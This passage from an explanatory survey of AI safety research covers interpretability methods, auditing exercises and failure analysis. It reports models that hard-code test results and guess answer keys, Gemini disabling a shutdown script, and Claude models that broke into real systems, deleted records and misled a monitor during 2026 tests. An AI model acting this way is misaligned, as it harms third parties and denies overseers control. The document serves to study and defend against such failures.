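For images, attribution methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel, much like the gradient of the loss that attackers follow. People often judged these maps by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird in a picture of a bird seemed like a good explanation.

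Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block, starting from the layers nearest the output, and compared the new map at each stage with the original. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained its learning should have changed completely.

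Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Two other methods gave a mixed result. When the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, their maps lost almost all correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the outline of the bird was still visible after several more blocks were randomised. These methods multiply the gradient by the picture, or do something similar, so the picture's shapes remain in the map however the model changes.

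In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if they explained the answer. Some saliency maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that isn't trained on data.

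*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends guided backpropagation, the method that failed the weight test. It shows that the test's outcome depends on the images used. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also produce a new map whenever the weights changed.

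### Methods that look inside

Mechanistic methods work with activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on them:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. A probe might estimate whether a prompt asks for something harmful. If the probe works, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Likewise, in the X-ray study, evidence that the network could identify the hospital was not enough to show that it relied on that information.

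Interventions on activations can fill this gap. In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs, such as an X-ray with and without its metal token, and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the diagnosis changes, those activations carry some of the token's influence. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength, and v is often the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts. Researchers can also delete a direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests. If the claim is true, deleting that direction should jailbreak the model, and anyone with the weights can check whether it does. The paper also warns about self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate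 for the missing piece, so an intervention may show no effect even when the piece normally matters.

Probes need labels, so researchers must already know what they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't. An SAE rewrites the activations as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

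ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one concept that people can recognise. They, or another language model, name a latent by reading the texts that activate it. For example, one latent activates on mentions of living rooms.

Circuit tracing tries to connect such features into a series of steps. Researchers replace parts of the network with sparse substitutes that imitate them, then graph how strongly each active feature drives later features and the answer for one prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of the country with a maple leaf on its flag, the graph might lead from "maple leaf" through "Canada" to "Ottawa". Since the graph describes the substitutes, researchers have to test it on the original network, for instance by swapping the "Canada" features for "Japan"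 features and checking whether the answer becomes Tokyo. Full graphs are huge, so researchers also have to prune them and sometimes adjust them by hand.

A newer method describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The descriptions still read as plausible and became more informative during training. Saliency maps had misled people by looking plausible, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

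### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, classifiers (probes) trained on their latents might be expected to beat those trained on raw activations, at least when data are scarce or conditions change. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. The SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. They also brought no average gain when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight data sets with changed conditions, such as text in another language, they often did worse than an ordinary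 linear probe.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on a further 3,850 from different sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to do better on the new prompts because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect on both sets. A probe using a single latent couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 could, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts.

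The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers removed such clues before the main comparison, which helped the linear probes too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose the same kind of flaw.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not do best in this comparison. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is separate from whether SAEs find those concepts. Marks also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier is not really interpretability, so its success counts against the whole field, not just SAEs.

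The objection is fair, but other experiments test more directly whether SAEs find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a modern version of Adebayo and colleagues' test. In many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on real models, both on reconstruction accuracy and on how easily another model could explain their latents. So a high score on either measure can't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

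### Auditing exercises

Auditing is closer to what safety teams need. Someone trains a model to have a hidden fault, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In an early exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automates the investigator.

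Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which made 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2). An AI agent questioned each model, with one extra tool per run, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

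| Agent's tools | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had been trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models with the stricter training, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse. Honesty steering hurt the agent's performance because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

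Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE gave the agent latents about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In another case, an SAE raised the detection rate for a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16, but two black-box tools reached 15 in 16.

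These results don't show that black-box tools will work best in general. The best one, which gets a model to continue raw text, did well mainly on models trained on documents, where it found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. On the hardest models, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models a future system with a real hidden fault would resemble most. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that deliberate, narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

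White-box methods have done better since. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. They also used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model took some situations to be tests without mentioning it.

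### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Under its new approach, which Nanda and colleagues called "pragmatic interpretability", the team would choose a safety goal, find a measurable proxy task on current models, and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations more accurately, but later decided that this had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. Nanda and colleagues still consider full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, though Nanda had earlier told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

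Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This is probably the clearest case so far of an internal method correcting a safety test on a commercial model. The meaning of the 8% is less certain, since Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from removing the recognition or from side effects of the steering.

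Anthropic's interpretability team has moved the same way. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main long-term aim used to be to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team looks for misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, and investigates incidents such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems.

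Some researchers have not lowered their hopes for interpretability. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in a 26,000-word essay that neural networks may be easier to understand than people think, according to a report relayed by Newsroom America in October 2026. Other researchers responded with both praise and scepticism.

### The argument from hidden faults

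Many people count interpretability as safety research because of an argument with three premises:

1. Tests of behaviour cannot rule out hidden faults.
2. Evidence from inside a model can.
3. Present methods supply that evidence.

Tests of behaviour can miss problems such as backdoors. If a backdoor's trigger is a random string of twelve lower-case letters, there are about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, and testers who tried a million a second would need some 3,000 years to try them all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that some notions of discrimination depend on how an algorithm works, so a fair process and an unfair one could produce identical outputs.

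One objection is that no safety practice rules out every fault, and that studying behaviour is often enough. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not need to examine its internals.

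That investigation relied on the model writing down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing exercise, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The premise is true as worded, and it is becoming more important in practice.

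The claim that internal evidence can rule out hidden faults is much harder to defend. Most of these methods examine a model's activations on particular inputs. If none of those inputs contains a backdoor's trigger, the activations may show no trace of the backdoor, and investigators still have to guess which inputs would reveal it. A fault may also lie in whatever the method leaves out, and Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that SAEs can leave out a great deal.

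Defenders can reply that faults sometimes leave traces even on ordinary inputs. In *AuditBench*, the SAE tool pointed to the bias against regulation using only 50 generic prompts. This shows only that internal evidence can reveal some faults, but the defenders need only a weaker premise, that internal methods can catch some faults that tests miss. If tests missed 10% of faults, a probe missed 30%, and their errors were independent, only 3% would escape both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly recommends mechanistic methods as one layer of defence among several, not as a guarantee.

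According to the same survey, the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested for present methods. Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear whether new mechanistic techniques are broadly useful or can compete with simpler ones. The audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are a partial answer, since internal methods contributed something that the ordinary tests had missed.

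But the argument doesn't need its third premise. A failed trial of a cancer drug is still cancer research, and work on methods for finding hidden faults can likewise be safety research before the methods succeed. The methods' record should affect how much funding the work gets. With the second premise weakened and the third dropped, the argument is sound, but it supports only methods that aim to be faithful to the computation, not explanations designed to reassure people.

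### The refused loan

The applicant in the earlier example had a 10% predicted chance of approval and didn't get the loan. Suppose the refusal was correct because the applicant could not have repaid the money. Many people would still say that the bank owes the applicant an explanation. The explanation wouldn't prevent any harm, since the decision was right. The bank owes it as a matter of fairness or respect, because people are entitled to know the reasons for important decisions about them.

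If the model had been using the postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, the applicant could have challenged the decision, and the bank could have discovered it was wrongly refusing other people too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count such discrimination among the harms that safety research should reduce. On their view, research into explanations that expose it is safety research, and I see no good reason to exclude it just because the victims are borrowers. Research into wording a correct refusal more helpfully is harder to count as safety research.

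The two purposes also call for different explanations. An applicant mostly needs to know what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income, and Shapley values or a plain sentence may be enough. An investigator looking for discrimination needs to know how the model uses the postcode, which may require examining its internals. A bank has a reason to prefer explanations that discourage complaints, so persuasive but unfaithful ones are a particular danger here.

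The same interpretability methods can be used for safety research and for other work. Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. Marks values the result because it needed no labelled data that isolated gender, and thinks the same approach might one day distinguish a model that reports what is true from one that reports what people want to hear. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) define safety research broadly and list Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks among influential work on the risk of inadequate monitoring.

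### Curiosity about how networks work

Some researchers study neural networks simply out of curiosity about how they work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues accept curiosity as a source of ideas but want to limit it. They aim to explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task that would show whether the findings are useful. One reader replied that this kind of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the risks.

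*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* left out interpretability because of doubts about the mechanistic approach, according to a comment by one of its authors. The paper does cover model inspection and faithful explanations, so the exclusion seems to apply to the larger project of reverse-engineering networks.

If safety research must aim to reduce harm, an interpretability study done purely out of curiosity falls outside it, even if an auditor later relies on the results. Similarly, anatomy isn't medicine, although surgeons depend on it. But two people could run the same experiment on the same network, one out of curiosity and the other to find backdoors, and publish identical findings, yet only the second would be doing safety research.

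## Failure-mode analysis

Safety engineers studied how systems fail long before neural networks were widely used. They treat a component as one part of a larger system that includes people and procedures, so they can often do useful work without fully understanding the component itself. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates the discipline to around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws.

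### Faults, failures, hazards and accidents

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. Failure modes are the forms this departure can take. An error is part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or suspected cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it causes an error.

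*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of private data. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines an accident as the unplanned event that results in a loss.

Suppose an X-ray network has learned to rely on the metal token in the corner of the image. This fault may stay dormant until a hospital with different tokens starts using the network. The network then computes too low a score for a sick patient (an error) and reports healthy lungs (a failure). The failure mode is "misses pneumonia", as opposed to "reports pneumonia in a healthy patient" or "returns no report". The hazard is that the hospital is sending people home with untreated pneumonia. Some of them will recover anyway,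 so the hazard does not always lead to an accident, which in this case would be a patient's death.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) uses "fault" differently, for any event that contributes to the unwanted outcome, including a component failure or a human mistake.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and works forward to the consequences. A team goes through these steps and repeats them as the design changes:

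1. List what each part or step has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and rate its severity (S) from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and rate how often it is likely to occur (O) from 1 to 10.
5. List the controls that might catch the failure and rate how hard it is to detect (D), from 1 for almost certain detection to 10 for almost none.
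6. Multiply the ratings to get the risk priority number: RPN = S × O × D.
7. Decide what to do about each failure mode, starting with the highest numbers.

Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale in reverse, with 10 as the most likely to be detected. This is probably a mistake, because it would make easily detected failures look riskier than hard-to-detect ones.

The multiplication can give a bad ranking even when everyone uses the scales correctly. Here are two invented entries for the X-ray program:

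| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports healthy lungs when the patient has pneumonia | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Returns its report an hour late | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

A team working down the list would deal with late reports before missed pneumonia. But the ratings only show order, and a death is not two and a half times as bad as a delay just because its rating is two and a half times as high. If each point on the occurrence scale stood for a tenfold rise in frequency, a change from 2 to 4 would mean a failure was a hundred times as common, but would only double its RPN. The low detection rating also assumes that a radiologist carefully checks every image, but the radiologist may become less careful after months of seeing the program get it right.

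Quality Digest (2020) describes two manufacturing failures that both have an RPN of 240. One has ratings of 10, 8 and 3, and the few defective products that escape inspection can kill a customer. The other has ratings of 3, 8 and 10, and can cause only minor annoyance. The car industry knew about the problem and required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. AIAG (2008), an American car-industry body, advised against using the RPN as the main measure of risk. In a handbook written with its German counterpart, AIAG (2019) replaced it with "Action Priority" tables, which give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. So a team can drop the RPN and keep the rest of the method.

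### Fault trees and unsafe interactions

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, called the top event, to its possible causes, which analysts connect with gates. An AND gate requires all the causes below it, while an OR gate requires any one of them. For example, a hospital sends a pneumonia patient home untreated if the program misses the disease AND the radiologist either doesn't look at the image OR looks and agrees with the program.

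This tree has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event: a miss with no check, and a miss with a mistaken check. Suppose the program misses 5% of cases, and the radiologist skips 2% of images and wrongly agrees with 10% of misses. NASA describes the usual calculation, which adds up the probabilities of the cut sets:

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.006

That is 6 in every 1,000 pneumonia patients. The result depends heavily on whether the program and the radiologist make different mistakes. If the radiologist also misses half of the faint shadows that the program misses, the figure rises to 26 in 1,000. A fault tree also includes only the causes that its makers considered realistic.

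System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut off its engines as soon as it touched down. Sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal for those sensors. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. It met its written requirements, but none of them said to ignore the false signals.

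The analysis has four steps. First, analysts decide which losses and hazards to consider. Second, they draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller (a person, a team or a program) acts on something and receives feedback from it. Third, they examine how each control action could be unsafe. For example, a radiologist who can put a patient's discharge on hold might not do so when the patient is sick, or might keep a healthy patient in a bed that someone else needs. The hold could also come after the patient has left, or end too soon. Finally, analysts write scenarios that explain how each of these could happen, such as the radiologist's screen showing yesterday's images.

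Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are leading advocates of the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to fewer major incidents, by at least four, if they had been found earlier. This is encouraging, but it is an estimate made in hindsight. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so a team choosing between two hazards needs another way to judge which is more likely.

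### Applying the methods to machine learning

Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. The results are therefore first impressions from people without training in safety engineering.

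Interviewees welcomed the structure, and several liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they value. But one researcher said that a large model's functions are spread throughout it and have no clear boundaries between them. Others could easily name failure modes but doubted that they could name them all. They also questioned how either method would work for a language model with no fixed use. A product manager thought both methods were a long way from the industry's engineering culture, where companies reward teams for launching products. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can be used to decide whether a product should exist. An FMEA might slightly improve the safety of a program that guesses people's gender, but it would not address the objection that such guesses should not be automated.

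Recent work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, favours STPA. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a company that uses AI agents to write its own code. They set aside FMEA because it focuses on individual components, and fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger. They also could not assign a probability to each step, because there is no record of past catastrophes of this kind to estimate from.

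Carlucci and colleagues built a picture of a typical developer from public documents, then applied STPA and two related methods, one for finding gaps in a system's early design documents and one for examining how ordinary variation in people's work can weaken safeguards. The public documents were fairly detailed on monitoring and access controls, but they named nobody responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents or pausing a system. They named someone who could expand an AI system's use but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have such people without saying so, and that other analysts would plausibly find a different set of hazards.

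If a monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm, an agent may finish a harmful change before anyone can act, even though the monitor works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly identifies the timing and duration of control actions as particularly hard to get right, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

### Catalogues of failures

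A failure taxonomy is a structured catalogue of failure modes. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), from Microsoft, combined two kinds of failure that earlier lists had treated separately. Intentional failures are caused by an attacker trying, for example, to make a model err or to extract private training data. Unintentional failures occur when a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Microsoft changed its software development process to account for the taxonomy.

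The definition of unintentional failure is too narrow because it only covers behavior that is correct in some sense. It fits a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess, but not an X-ray network that gives wrong answers at a new hospital. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists both reward hacking and distribution shift as unintentional failures, which seems more sensible.

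Microsoft used a different procedure for agents. Its red team worked with people across the company on an FMEA of existing and expected agents, described in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025). They found several failure modes unique to agents, especially where several agents work together. After a year of testing, Microsoft added seven more failure modes, including supply chain compromise, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026). The seven additions in 14 months probably reflect both substantial gaps in the original analysis and rapid changes in agents.

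Catalogues can also start from failures that have already happened. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) classifies incidents by the system's purpose, how it worked, and the technical cause of the harm, such as concept drift. This excludes imaginary problems but also leaves out anything that nobody has reported. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a program that builds a taxonomy from records of a particular agent system's runs. It sorts failures by whether the remedy is to repair the software around the agents, change an agent's role, or supply knowledge about the task. The paper avoids saying that the program "infers" the taxonomy, because there is no true taxonomy to find.

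### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The tests required the models to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. The models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

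The misconfiguration was the same in all four cases. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left access open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered. What the models then did, and what came of it, differed:

| Model | Conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained away signs that the internet was real and published a malicious software package | 15 outside systems installed the package, and the model entered a security company's live database |
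| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a copy, and stopped on realising the mistake | Unauthorised access to unrelated third parties' accounts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it | Bulk download of user data and deletion of records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access to third parties |

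When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now considers their conduct misaligned because they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

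The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. When the signs were more obvious, it acknowledged more often that the target might be real, but it carried on about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when told outright that it was on the public internet.

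Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In a fault tree, the open connection, the models' conduct and the absence of safeguards would sit under an AND gate, so removing any one of them would probably have prevented most of the harm. But fixing the connection would not change the models' conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

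An analyst using STPA would also examine two further results. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the second result, a reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

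An FMEA would have had to give this failure a very high detection rating, meaning that it was hard to detect, since the earliest incident dates from January and Anthropic found it only in August. Such an analysis is much easier to draw up afterwards, though. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. The assessment is also Anthropic's account of its own models, and relies heavily on AI systems to grade the evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

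### Specification gaming

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the models' conduct, but it suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to break out of test environments more than others. Reward hacking is a form of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but defeats its purpose.

Under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, a system can fail by not meeting its specification, or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. The Mars lander's software failed in the second way. Learning systems add a difficulty, because training rewards whatever scores well and so tends to find gaps in the specification. Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem, since the agent that ran past the coin had a correct reward but learned the wrong goal from it.

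Specification gaming covers several failure modes with different causes and remedies. During the training of Mythos 5, an automated classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes as ones in which the model recognised a constraint and justified getting around it. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation, which calls for better tests. In 15.5% it guessed the likely contents of the answer key, and in 12.7% it found a loophole in the rules.

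Reward hacking matters outside training if the habit spreads. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more prone to reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of a cyberattack that another company's models had carried out. This version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. A partial remedy is to make some training tasks impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried they made the model lazy, but now considers the omission a mistake.

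Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is poorly suited to finding failures in which a system games its reward. The team begins by listing what the system is supposed to do, and if that list has the same gap as the reward, nobody will notice the gap. The controls may not help either, since an output that games a test passes it by definition.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For an exercise like Anthropic's, the main claim might be that the exercise cannot harm outsiders. That claim could rest on three smaller ones: that the environment has no internet access, that the model would stop if it reached a real system, and that a monitor would catch the model if it failed to stop.

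The incidents contradicted the claims about access and stopping. The reasoning that accompanied Mythos 5's misconduct also misled one of the monitors, so monitoring was not an independent backup. A safety case that multiplied the three protections' failure probabilities as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Mylius argues that developers cannot be highly certain they have found every significant risk unless they search for hazards systematically. Their published safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method. This is a good reason to use STPA, although STPA doesn't guarantee a complete list, as Carlucci and colleagues' remark about different analysts shows. Mylius also cites a prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because security and deceptive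 models are hard problems. Mylius suggests that even without such a safety case, the scenarios from an STPA would give developers a more accurate idea of the risks they were accepting.

### A method or a subfield

Much of failure analysis looks like a method that the other subfields share, and many of the failures it catalogues, such as distribution shift and adversarial attacks, are problems those subfields study. Someone using an FMEA might find that an X-ray network could fail at a new hospital, but robustness researchers would still have to work out how to prevent it. People can also research the method itself, as the car industry did when it replaced the RPN, but that doesn't necessarily make it a subfield of AI safety, just as statistics doesn't become a branch of medicine when statisticians improve medical methods.

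STPA has a stronger case for being a distinct subject of study, because it deals with interactions among models, software, people and organisations. Testing Mythos 5 alone could not have shown that its written reasoning would mislead a particular monitor. Nor can testing any model show that nobody has the authority to pause it. This claim is narrower than the Engineering Conception, which defines all AI safety research as the application of safety engineering's methods.

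Some of the problems STPA finds aren't technical. A company can shorten a 30-minute monitoring delay by writing better software, but it has to appoint someone to fill a gap in authority. Carlucci and colleagues found both problems in the same study, so a definition of safety research that admits only technical work would exclude half of their results.

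## Where the subfields overlap

Researchers in any of the subfields described so far could work on a hospital's X-ray program that misses pneumonia. Those from different subfields would look for different causes, try different remedies and judge success by different standards, so the field could be divided by cause, by remedy or by standard of success.

### Cause, response and standard

| Subfield | Cause of failure | Response | Usual standard |
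|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Mostly chance | Withstand it | Average over the changed data, or over the worst group |
| Adversarial attacks and defences | An attacker | Withstand it, sometimes detect it | Worst permitted input |
| OOD detection | Mostly chance | Detect it | Average over test inputs |
| Explainability | Either | Explain it | Mostly average |
| Failure analysis | Either | Analyse it | Worst credible outcome, sometimes weighted by likelihood |

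Sorting the subfields by the cause of failure separates adversarial attacks from everything else, but it leaves no clear place for explainability and failure analysis, because an investigator would use much the same probes on a deliberately planted backdoor as on a shortcut the model learned by accident.

Sorting by response merges the first two rows, since both aim to give the right answer despite a change. It also splits the work on attacks, because methods that detect adversarial examples now belong with OOD detection.

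Sorting research by whether its standard is worst-case or average performance splits robustness instead. Group DRO, which trains on the worst group, belongs with adversarial training because both minimise a maximum loss. Effective robustness belongs in the other category because it is calculated from average accuracy.

A single method can belong to two subfields. Lee and colleagues proposed their Mahalanobis score as a detector of both OOD inputs and adversarial examples. The formula and the response to a flagged input are the same for both, but the detector's average performance on test inputs is little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who can study it and search for an input it misses.

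### Detecting an attack and withstanding it

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, detectors can handle attacks at most twice as large as classifiers can. Detecting an adversarial example seems easier than classifying it because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

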